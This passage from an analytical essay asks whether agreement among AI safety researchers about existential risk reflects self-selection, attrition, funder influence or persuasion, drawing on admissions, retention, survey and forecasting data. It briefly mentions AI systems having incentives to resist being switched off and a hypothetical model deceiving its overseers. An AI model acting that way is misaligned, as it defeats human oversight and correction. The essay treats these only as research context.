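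Doubters seem more likely to be put off before they apply for anything. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as wary of the field as people are of a stranger hoping to convert them. Transformer also reports Krueger's view that some claims on LessWrong led established academics to dismiss its users as ignorant and overconfident. Academics who stay away for these reasons never appear in admissions data. They have made their own choice, as the self-selection argument requires, but partly to avoid the community, and they might have estimated the danger as higher if they had heard the arguments from a colleague.

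In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruism's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They found that the movement sought to change who belongs to expert communities as well as what those communities study. If one community influences who counts as an expert on AI risk, people who stay away from it have less say about that risk, however much they know about machine learning.

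### How many researchers came this way

Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI safety researchers entered through effective altruism or the rationalist community. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed longtermists, people who prioritize humanity's long-term future, about how they had become involved. That survey covered other causes as well as AI, and it predates the field's recent growth. Regular surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers cover what respondents consider important, but many respondents do not work on AI safety. Measuring the share would require listing people who do safety research, including those at companies and universities, and asking each of them how they first heard of the field.

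MATS had trained more than 450 people by early 2026. If 80% of them now work in AI safety, that is about 360 researchers. *Field Building Analysis* cites an estimate that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, so MATS alumni would make up roughly a third of it. This share is probably too high, since the 80% covers only earlier fellows and the field has grown. It also doesn't measure the influence of effective altruism, because some fellows had no connection with the movement before they applied, and many researchers who never attended MATS came to the field through LessWrong.

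How much self-selection can explain depends on the share of researchers who came through effective altruism and the rationalist community. Suppose 70% did, and nearly all of them were already worried about AI. Then most of the agreement could have arisen before anyone met a funder. If the share is 30%, the views of the other 70% need a different explanation. Those researchers might have been just as worried beforehand for their own reasons, or changed their minds after entering the field.

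### The newcomers of 2025 and 2026

The communities probably have less influence over recruitment than they once did. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra told the publication that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer-science departments. Government institutes and AI companies now offer safety jobs, so a civil servant or engineer can move into the field without attending a student group or reading Yudkowsky.

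Newcomers also have more reasons to join. MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme on a mailing list for language researchers, offering a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing time, and housing. In 2024 Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe dryly explained why one kind of interpretability research was popular: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A student who joins for those reasons may have a p(doom) of 1%, or may never have estimated one.

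A more varied pool of applicants doesn't guarantee a more varied field, because the number of places has grown more slowly than the number of applicants. Suppose a programme once had 100 applicants, ten of whom doubted that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It now has 2,000 applicants, 800 of them doubters, and 120 places. The table shows how many doubters would get in if worried applicants had various advantages over equally able doubters.

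| Chance of a place for a worried applicant, compared with a doubter | Doubters among the 120 fellows |
|---|---|
| The same | 48 |
| Twice as high | 30 |
| Three times as high | 22 |
| Six times as high | 12 |
| Ten times as high | 8 |

Doubters used to make up 10% of applicants, and if selectors ignore belief, they make up 40% of fellows now. For the programme to stay at 10%, worried applicants would need to be six times as likely as doubters to get in. A preference that strong would be hard to produce by accident with a formula like MATS's, but a series of smaller preferences could combine to produce it. As competition for places increases, uniformity depends more on the selectors and less on the applicants' own choices. If the entrants of 2026 are as uniform as those of 2016, self-selection will explain that uniformity less well than it did in 2016.

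No survey yet compares the beliefs of people who entered in 2025 and 2026 with those of earlier entrants. Newcomers have shifted the field's average before, if the researcher who told Garfinkel that a less alarmed generation arrived around 2016 remembers correctly. The newest entrants could make the field more or less alarmed. Warnings about AI now reach people who have never heard of effective altruism, and some of the professionals in the recent interviews gave up secure jobs because of them. A lawyer who joins at 45 for that reason may have the same p(doom) as earlier entrants despite a very different background.

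MATS could measure self-selection and the effect of its own admissions decisions with fairly little extra work, because it already has applicants' answers on other subjects, their scores and its final decisions for more than 2,000 people in one round. It could add a question about p(doom) and hide the answers from everyone involved in selection. Comparing applicants with other machine learning students would then show how much people had selected themselves, and comparing accepted with rejected applicants would show how much MATS's selection had added.

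## Why dissenters leave and what their leaving does

Admissions data could show who gets into AI safety, but the field's make-up also depends on who leaves. The third premise of the self-selection argument is that doubters tend to leave.

### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) suggests a reason why some cults grow more fervent after a prophecy fails. The most sceptical members leave first, which raises the average belief among those who remain, so the group could become more fanatical even if no individual did. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the evidence or with one's own past actions. On that account, people who gave away their property to wait for a flying saucer each believe harder because they can't bear to admit the mistake.

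He took the name from a method physicists use to cool a cloud of trapped atoms. The atoms move at different speeds, and the barrier around them is only a little higher than their average energy, so now and then an unusually fast one escapes. Each atom that escapes takes more than the average energy, which lowers the average for the rest.

One of his examples is the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand. When her long affair with Nathaniel Branden came out, a substantial fraction of her followers went with Branden, and those who stayed with Rand were mostly people who really believed in her. Another is a mailing list on which a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit. The list then moved sharply to the left.

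Yudkowsky adds that some of Rand's remaining followers may have been undecided and heard only one side after the split. If that made them more devout, this part of the change came from persuasion rather than attrition. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because the doubters' departure causes both.

These are anecdotes, and the cult research is shaky. Yudkowsky relied on the classic study *When Prophecy Fails*, and by November 2025 LessWrong users were discussing a debunking of it. Even without that study, a group agrees more once its dissenters leave, but the claim that moderates leave first needs evidence.

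Yudkowsky advised groups to be slow to expel anyone. If a group throws out its oddest member, its average shifts and somebody else becomes the oddest. A well-known contrarian also protects milder critics, who no longer stand out. But Yudkowsky saw some truth in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only once its members stop trying to keep it accessible to outsiders. A safety organisation that kept reopening the question of whether AI is dangerous would get little research done.

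### Five years of departures

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 70 are highly worried about AI, 20 are moderately worried and 10 are hardly worried. Each year 5% of the highly worried leave, along with 10% of the moderately worried and 30% of the hardly worried. Nobody joins and nobody changes their mind. The number left in each group after t years is

n(t) = n(0) × (1 − d)^t

where n(0) is the number at the start and d is the yearly departure rate. For the hardly worried, this gives 10 × 0.7⁵, or 1.7 people after five years.

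| Year | Highly worried | Moderately worried | Hardly worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 (70%) | 20.0 (20%) | 10.0 (10%) | 100.0 |
| 1 | 66.5 (73%) | 18.0 (20%) | 7.0 (8%) | 91.5 |
| 3 | 60.0 (77%) | 14.6 (19%) | 3.4 (4%) | 78.0 |
| 5 | 54.2 (80%) | 11.8 (17%) | 1.7 (2.5%) | 67.7 |

Nearly all the hardly worried researchers have left, but the average p(doom) has barely changed, rising from 23% to 26% if the three groups' estimates are 30%, 10% and 1%. Attrition of this kind removes open disagreement without making a field much more alarmed, so it couldn't explain most of the gap between safety leaders and other machine-learning researchers. Most of that gap would have to come from who enters the field or from persuasion.

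About 32 people leave over the five years, and 16 of them are highly worried. The hardly worried leave at six times the rate of the highly worried, but they start out as a much smaller group, so only half as many of them leave. A journalist who interviewed every leaver might therefore conclude that doubt had little to do with it. To see the difference in rates, the journalist would also need to know how many people of each kind there were to begin with.

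New recruits weaken the effect if enough of them are doubters. Suppose recruits always have the original 70/20/10 mix. If they only replace the people who leave, the hardly worried still fall to 3.7% after five years. If the field grows by 25% a year, their share settles at about 6%, because newcomers arrive faster than the doubters among them leave. (In the long run, each group's size is proportional to its share of recruits divided by the sum of the growth rate and its departure rate.) In a field growing this fast, the beliefs of recruits matter more than those of leavers. Growth near that rate is realistic, at least for the surrounding movement, since CEA reports that engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025.

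### Exit and voice

A doubter could stay and argue instead of leaving. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) distinguishes "exit", leaving without trying to fix what is wrong, from "voice", speaking up to fix it. Loyalty can lead people to stay and speak up. But exit can undermine voice, because those who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, may leave first.

Hirschman drew his examples from railways and schools. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* describes how Nigerian businesses with cargo to ship abandoned the railways for trucks. These businesses had been the customers most likely to complain, and managers didn't worry much about the lost revenue because the government subsidised the railways. Similarly, losing the complaints of its most demanding parents may hurt a public school more than the shock of their departure helps it.

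Somewhat like the subsidised railway, a safety non-profit that lives on grants keeps its income when a critical researcher leaves, as long as the donor is happy. A good machine-learning engineer who begins to doubt the danger can find well-paid work elsewhere, while a colleague who has spent eight years writing about AI takeover may have nowhere obvious to go. The field would then lose the doubters with the most technical skill and keep those who have the most to lose by arguing with their employer.

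However, Hirschman's leavers aren't necessarily moderates. Those with the highest standards might be the most alarmed people in the building.

Hirschman also thought that people who give up a lot to join a group are slower to complain about it. Immigrants to the United States had given up so much to get there that they felt they had to be happy, so they put off admitting any qualms. When they could no longer suppress those qualms, they campaigned with unusual force. Someone who gave up a secure career and spent a year applying for safety jobs could be equally slow to admit that she now thinks the risk is small. Her silence would look the same as that of someone afraid of a funder.

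### How many people leave

The best retention figures are for effective altruism, not AI safety. In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed six sources. He counted people as dropouts if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work that it commonly considers high-impact, though not every source fitted that definition.

| Sample | People | Period | Share lost |
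|---|---|---|---|
| One member's acquaintances who gave about 50% of income, or the equivalent | 16 | 5 years | 44% fell below that level |
| His acquaintances who gave about 10% | 22 | 5 years | 64% fell below that level |
| CEA's early team | 17 | 9 years | 18% |
| Guests at a CEA weekend in 2014 | 69 | 6 years | 14% |
| Speakers at that weekend | 24 | 6 years | 4% |
| Respondents to the EA Survey | about 1,500 | 4 years | 40% |
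| 80,000 Hours' most important career changers | about 27 | about 2 years | 0% |
| Giving What We Can members, who pledge part of their income | not given | 5 years | 23% |

Todd estimated that about 10% of the most engaged and socially integrated members would drop out or become less involved over five years. His estimate was 20% for the top 2,000 or so, 30% for enthusiasts with weaker social ties, and 40% for people who had pledged money but did little else. He said these numbers were not especially robust. Some of the samples are tiny, and for several his colleagues relied partly on their own knowledge of who was still involved.

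CEA (2021) got a similar result for the movement's professionals. Of the people at a virtual conference who said they worked for an EA organisation, 95.3% were still involved by at least one of several measures. If the same share stayed each year, about 21% would leave in five years. Among everyone who had used CEA's projects in 2020, only 50–70% had used one again by the 2021 count, but CEA mostly matched people by e-mail address and would have missed anyone who changed theirs.

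Retention this high limits how much attrition can change opinion in the field. In the example, 32% of researchers left, and about a quarter of the leavers were hardly worried. If only 20% left, with the same proportion hardly worried, that group would fall from 10% of the field to about 6%. If 10% left, it would fall to about 8%. But safety researchers may not resemble effective altruists, and the hardly worried could make up far more than a quarter of those who leave.

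Todd deliberately didn't judge whether people had dropped out for good or bad reasons. He guessed that having friends and colleagues in the movement matters most in keeping people from leaving. If that is true of AI safety, a doubter with many friends in Berkeley may stay longer than a worried researcher who works alone in Leeds, and the link between belief and departure will be weaker than the third premise requires.

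People who leave are hard to survey. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* cites Giving What We Can's finding that 1.7% of its members left each year, while another 4.7% stopped replying. So for every person who announced a departure, nearly three went silent, and nobody knows whether they had changed their minds, lost their jobs or ignored the e-mails.

Todd's figures also predate the November 2022 collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. When Rethink Priorities surveyed the movement again in the winter of 2023–24, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year. Complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. This suggests that disagreement about AI pushes some people away from effective altruism, but the survey only reached people still close enough to the movement to fill it in.

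### People who left because they were more worried

The best-publicised departures from safety work went in the opposite direction. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". Nolan (2025) quotes him in an article on Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher who quit. Adler called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly on the company's governance staff, told Fortune that nearly half of the employees who had worked on long-term risks had left.

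Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI prompted his close colleague Rosie Campbell to resign too, according to Futurism. OpenAI had dissolved his team when he left, and changes at the company over the previous year had already unsettled her. *The Singularity Paradox*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also quit in 2026 because he feared what AI might do.

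These people disagreed with their employers rather than with the field. If they continue in safety work elsewhere, the field's average p(doom) doesn't change, but opinion within each organisation may become more uniform. For example, a company might have ten safety researchers, five with a p(doom) of 40% and five at 10%, while a non-profit has five at 40%. If the company's five most worried researchers move to the non-profit, the average across all fifteen stays at 30%, but everyone within each organisation now gives the same estimate.

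Accounts by people who stopped believing in the danger are harder to find. *Three Biases That Made Me Believe in AI Risk* is by a mathematician and computer scientist who came to think the arguments failed once they were restated in more accurate words. The writer's skills could already bring wealth, fun, respect and power, so only "cosmic significance" was left to desire, and AI risk offered that. The writer clearly changed their mind, but doesn't appear to have left a safety job.

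### The founding of Mechanize

In 2025 the researchers Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI and forecasts its progress, to start a company called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could learn to do human jobs. Fortune reported that their stated aim was "the full automation of the economy" and that they called the potential market "absurdly large", citing $18 trillion a year in American wages. People online mocked Besiroglu and questioned Epoch's integrity.

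The founders had not recently changed their minds, although their departure can look like doubters leaving the field. Barnett and Erdil had argued about the future of AI in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an episode of Epoch AI's own podcast, and Barnett had for years publicly opposed slowing AI down. Barnett has put the chance that all intelligent life will go extinct this century at about 1%. This is not his p(doom), because a world in which AI had replaced humanity would still contain intelligent life. He thinks faster progress is probably good because it would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive now.

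In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi disagreed with nearly all of this but thought the founders' decision was "highly overdetermined" given their beliefs. The founders voiced their disagreement first and left later. If Epoch belongs to the field, they are therefore a counterexample to the premise that people enter the field only if they accept its claims. Some effective altruists had assumed that Epoch did belong, while others said it had never been a safety organisation.

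Money may have mattered too. A commenter on a post by Chris Leong on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that optimists about AI could easily find financial opportunities that depended on their staying optimistic. A researcher who thinks AI is safe can start an AI company with a clear conscience, while one who expects catastrophe may feel unable to. During an AI boom, that difference alone would make optimists leave non-profits faster than pessimists.

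Leong concluded that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire to forecast or evaluate AI. He valued a range of opinions in these organisations because it counters bias, but thought this worked only if colleagues could share information without fear that someone would use it to speed up AI. He called the launch "a massive burning of the commons". He also expected Epoch to find it harder to raise money, since funders would have to consider what its staff might do next.

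Others replied that if an organisation hires only people who expect AGI soon, its forecasts will repeat what it already believed. Leong said he hadn't proposed that. Another participant pointed out that an employer could look for people who expect AGI late but still don't want to hasten it. That rule would allow some disagreement about dates but exclude anyone who, like Barnett, thinks acceleration is beneficial.

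Three departures barely change the average view of a field of around a thousand people, but the reaction to them could change it more. If employers start screening out people who might leave to build AI, and funders avoid organisations that don't screen, the field will lose many doubters who would have stayed for years. Attrition would then have led to gatekeeper and funder selection. With fewer dissenters left in the field, later counts of departures would be lower, which would make the field look more stable.

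### Sorting departures by cause

| Who left | Apparent reason | Does it support the exit premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, Adler | Conflict with employer over risk | No, they were more worried |
| Campbell | Changes at work and a colleague's exit | No |
| Coxon | Fear of AI | No |
| Mechanize's founders | New business, in line with long-held views | Partly, since doubters left but had not changed their minds |
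| Writer of *Three Biases* | Changed belief | Unclear, as no safety job is known |

None of these people reported leaving because a grant ended. That proves little, because famous researchers and employees of rich companies are overrepresented among those whose departures make the news. A sceptic leaving because a funder refused to renew her grant is evidence of funder selection, while a sceptic leaving because she expects a refusal is evidence of funder pressure. Both are counted as ordinary departures in a retention rate.

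The reason a researcher gives for leaving can be honest but incomplete. Suppose a researcher earns $120,000 at a non-profit and has a standing offer of $300,000 from a software company. She turns it down while she believes her work might help prevent a catastrophe. Then her p(doom) falls from 20% to 1%, she accepts the offer, and she tells her colleagues that she needs a bigger flat. A survey would record that she left for higher pay, although she had turned down the same offer until her belief changed.

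Some doubters stay and keep their influence. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has said that he grew more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and he remained in charge when the Mechanize founders left. Garfinkel was working on AI risk at Oxford when he gave his low estimate of it. Both were senior enough to speak openly. A junior researcher with the same opinion might keep it to herself, and she would not appear in the retention figures or the published accounts of leaving. Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, even though many of his peers had. If he could stay quiet for that long at the companies where he worked, a less worried researcher could probably do so at a safety non-profit.

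## Whether researchers were selected or persuaded

Researchers might also agree because the arguments are good and the evidence supports them. Like self-selection, this explanation doesn't require researchers to be afraid of their funders. Geologists agree that continents move, for example, and few people attribute that agreement to self-selection.

Both explanations can be true of a student who joins the field because an essay persuaded her. They differ on how the essay affected its other readers. Imagine 1,000 students with a p(doom) of 2% who all read the essay. In one version, it raises all of them to 20%, and the 100 who like research join the field. In another, it raises only 100 of them to 20%, and those 100 join. Either way, the field gains 100 members with a p(doom) of 20% who can truthfully report that an argument changed their minds. But the average among all 1,000 readers is 20%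 in the first version and 3.8% in the second.

A good test has to follow everyone who hears the arguments, including people who never join the field. If the arguments are strong enough to convince most careful people, an unselected audience should move towards the field's estimates, and so should sceptics who come to understand the arguments. If the field mainly attracts people who were unusually receptive, most of the audience should barely change their views.

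### Short exposures

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, came closest to finding an unselected audience. In February and March 2022 Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation was about how researchers see AI and its future and, as Gates later explained, didn't mention AI safety, so worried researchers had no special reason to accept. But the response rate was very low, which Gates thought had tilted the sample towards friendly people.

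In interviews with AI researchers, Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people switching them off. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that interviewees were split on both. Some objectors expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

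A lasting effect on an interviewee's beliefs could be a firmer objection to the arguments rather than more worry about AI. There was also no comparison group, and interviewees who liked the interviewer may have overstated the effect. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, but Gates was less likely to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that none of those who did something new at work had expressed this interest. An argument can therefore affect researchers without recruiting them, and looking only at the field's members misses these cases.

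The survey in which Field found that a short text barely changed experts' opinions did have a comparison group. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

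The newest test, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), found a clear shift in views among a very unusual audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The size of the change depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

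| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed most, which fits the persuasion account, since people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. The fall among the experts came from only two people.

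Selection seems to have mattered much more than persuasion at the Harvard talk. When AI Impacts put nearly the same question to AI researchers in 2023, the average answer was 16.2%. The Harvard audience's average was already 34 points higher before the talk and rose another six points afterward. Some of the 34-point gap may come from differences between the surveys. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and ran their survey more than two years later. The six-point rise may also overstate persuasion, because people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker also co-wrote the study.

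A debate with two speakers on each side barely changed the audience's views. In June 2023 Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell. The LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand. A commenter on the post adds that 92% said they could change their minds. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reports that 3% did. The small net shift went against the motion, though problems with the final vote make even its direction uncertain. The Harvard audience may have moved more because it heard only one advocate, but the two audiences may also have differed in other ways.

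### Forecasters who argued for months

An hour may be too short for a complicated argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, held a much longer exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and could earn bonuses for explanations that persuaded others.

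The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The format may partly explain this. Participants who commented on the announcement described anonymous team-mates, hasty notes and waits of more than a week for replies. One said they had forgotten the original reasoning by the time a reply came. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also a selected group, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

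A smaller project in April and May 2023 fixed several of these problems. Eleven sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The organisers asked the two sides to find out why they disagreed and to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

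| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

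The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried participants became less worried. Even that change may not have come from persuasion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk began to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics had almost certainly studied the case. Their median member spent 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the worried side, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. If understanding the arguments were enough to bring a careful person to 20%, some of these sceptics should have moved a long way, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The arguments for scepticism moved the worried side almost as little, so this is not evidence that the sceptics were right.

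Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to more general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a forecasting method. Trammell's account of gradual dropout predicts a difference like this, because people who distrust long chains of argument are likely to drop out before the end.

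The project has a selection problem of its own, since the organisers recruited people because they disagreed strongly. Anyone the arguments could easily persuade had probably been persuaded already, in one direction or the other. Scientists in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about their own joint projects with opponents, and about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The lack of convergence is therefore evidence against the idea that the case for AI risk convinces everyone who understands it. It is much weaker evidence about how the case would affect a 20-year-old who has never thought about the subject, and the safety field mostly recruits people closer to that description.

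### Whether forecasters are selected too

Safety researchers can reply that selection also affects the superforecasters. A forecaster who became convinced that AI might kill everyone would have a strong reason to leave forecasting for safety work. This selection would leave the remaining forecasters unusually calm about AI, just as it makes safety researchers unusually worried.

This is right in principle, but the effect on the median is probably small. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If the most worried fifth of the original forecasters had left for safety work, today's median forecaster would have been at the 40th percentile of the original group. Assuming the same spread of opinion as in the earlier model of entry, a standard deviation of 1.8 in log-odds, the original median would have been about 1.6 times as high in odds, or 0.6%.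 For it to have been even 5%, far more than half of the forecasters would have had to leave. No source gives the number who left, but that many departures would be hard to miss.

People on both sides could be self-selected by temperament. One commenter on the tournament suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because joining a months-long forecasting contest was more unusual for them than for superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that their sceptics answered e-mails and met deadlines more reliably, and some early readers of their report guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants a personality test. If openness makes people more likely both to enter the field and to accept its arguments, researchers could be persuaded by arguments that would not have convinced most of their classmates.

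Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, so the worried experts' predictions can be compared with those of the calmer superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

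The experts' greater confidence in AI progress was therefore probably not just a matter of temperament, and even if it was, it improved their forecasts of that progress. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with participants' estimates of existential risk. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win mathematics competitions can still be wrong about whether it will then kill people.

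### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy offers a close parallel to AI safety, since it also has a field where most specialists hold an opinion that most of their colleagues reject. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of professional philosophers overall.

A theist might conclude that the people who know the arguments for God best find them convincing. An atheist would probably reply that believers are more likely to take up philosophy of religion. For self-selection to explain the whole gap in belief between these specialists and other philosophers, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in religion. That ratio is large but may be plausible, because few atheists want to spend a career on arguments for a being they think is imaginary.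 Gatekeepers and funders may also contribute, since religious colleges hire philosophers.

The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion how their beliefs had changed over their careers. Some had lost their faith and others had found it. In *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), she concludes that irrelevant factors such as upbringing and education definitely influence their philosophical views. More tentatively, she thinks this influence is a reason for worry.

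The parallel with philosophers of religion is limited, because many of them grew up in a faith. Safety researchers who were already worried about AI when they entered the field usually got the worry from something they read or heard, perhaps only a few years earlier, so their prior belief is more likely to have involved an argument. They can also run experiments on AI systems, and some of those experiments could show that they are wrong.

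### Worry outside the recruitment route

Some researchers who worry about AI did not come through the usual courses and fellowships, which makes persuasion a more plausible explanation. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and were eminent long before they began to warn the public in 2023. They said that the abilities of recent language models had changed their minds. Hinton left Google that year so that he could speak freely.

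Their careers didn't depend on Open Philanthropy. It had given Bengio's research institute in Montreal a grant for safety research in 2017, but a scientist of his standing could easily find money elsewhere. Their example also fits what the sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues, which was that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory.

Two famous converts could still be a misleading sample, because journalists seek out eminent people who are alarmed. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, are a fairer sample because a committee chose them for their research. Two of them, Hinton and Bengio, came to share the safety field's worry, while LeCun thinks it is baseless and puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero. Three people can't establish much, but it is hard to explain Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind by the field's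 entry filters or its funder.

Long lists of signatures are less informative than they look. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received money from Open Philanthropy, organised the statement. Many signatories already worked in the field, and the executives had commercial reasons to want influence over any regulation that followed. The list also doesn't show how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. The statement gives no probability, so people with a p(doom) of 1% and people with a p(doom) of 50% could both sign it sincerely.

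Polls that use the same sentence reach people who have not volunteered an opinion. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Sympathy for the field's most general claim is therefore common among voters whom no recruiter selected and no funder was paying. But agreeing with a pollster requires no commitment, and few of those voters would change careers over it. The largest surveys of AI researchers date from 2024, so they can't show whether more recent incidents involving AI have changed researchers' opinions.

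### What selected agreement is worth

An outsider with no time to study the arguments may want to know how much weight to give the field's opinion. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice should believe whichever side has more experts. He answered that the numbers matter only if the experts are at least partly independent. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

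Goldman put this in terms of probability. If expert X already believes a claim H, the agreement of a second expert, Y, adds something only when

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If someone would have believed a claim whether or not it was true, their agreement adds no further evidence for it. A strict entry filter has a similar effect on a whole field. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for AI risk and only those who accept it become researchers. If the danger is real, the case convinces 100 of them. If it isn't, a plausible mistake convinces 50. Either way, everyone in the field believes in the danger, so an outsider who asks only researchers learns nothing from their unanimity. She could learn something from the number who weren't convinced, 900 or 950, if she could find them and knew how many to expect in each case.

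Agreement becomes informative again when researchers could discover that they were wrong and would admit it. Ines, the researcher in the earlier example, started at 2% and revised her estimate after watching a model deceive its overseers. She might have stayed at 2% if her experiments had turned out differently, so her opinion depends partly on what AI systems do. A colleague who has been at 20% since his first year at university, and whose research never addresses the question, adds much less evidence.

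Trammell has worked out how much a person's history can matter. In his example, half the population are sceptics who start by giving a claim a probability of one in three, and half are enthusiasts who start at one in two. A researcher looks into the claim. There is a one-in-ten chance that her findings justify adding a sixth to her probability, a one-in-ten chance that they justify subtracting a sixth, and an eight-in-ten chance that they give her no reason to change it. She then announces that her probability is one in two.

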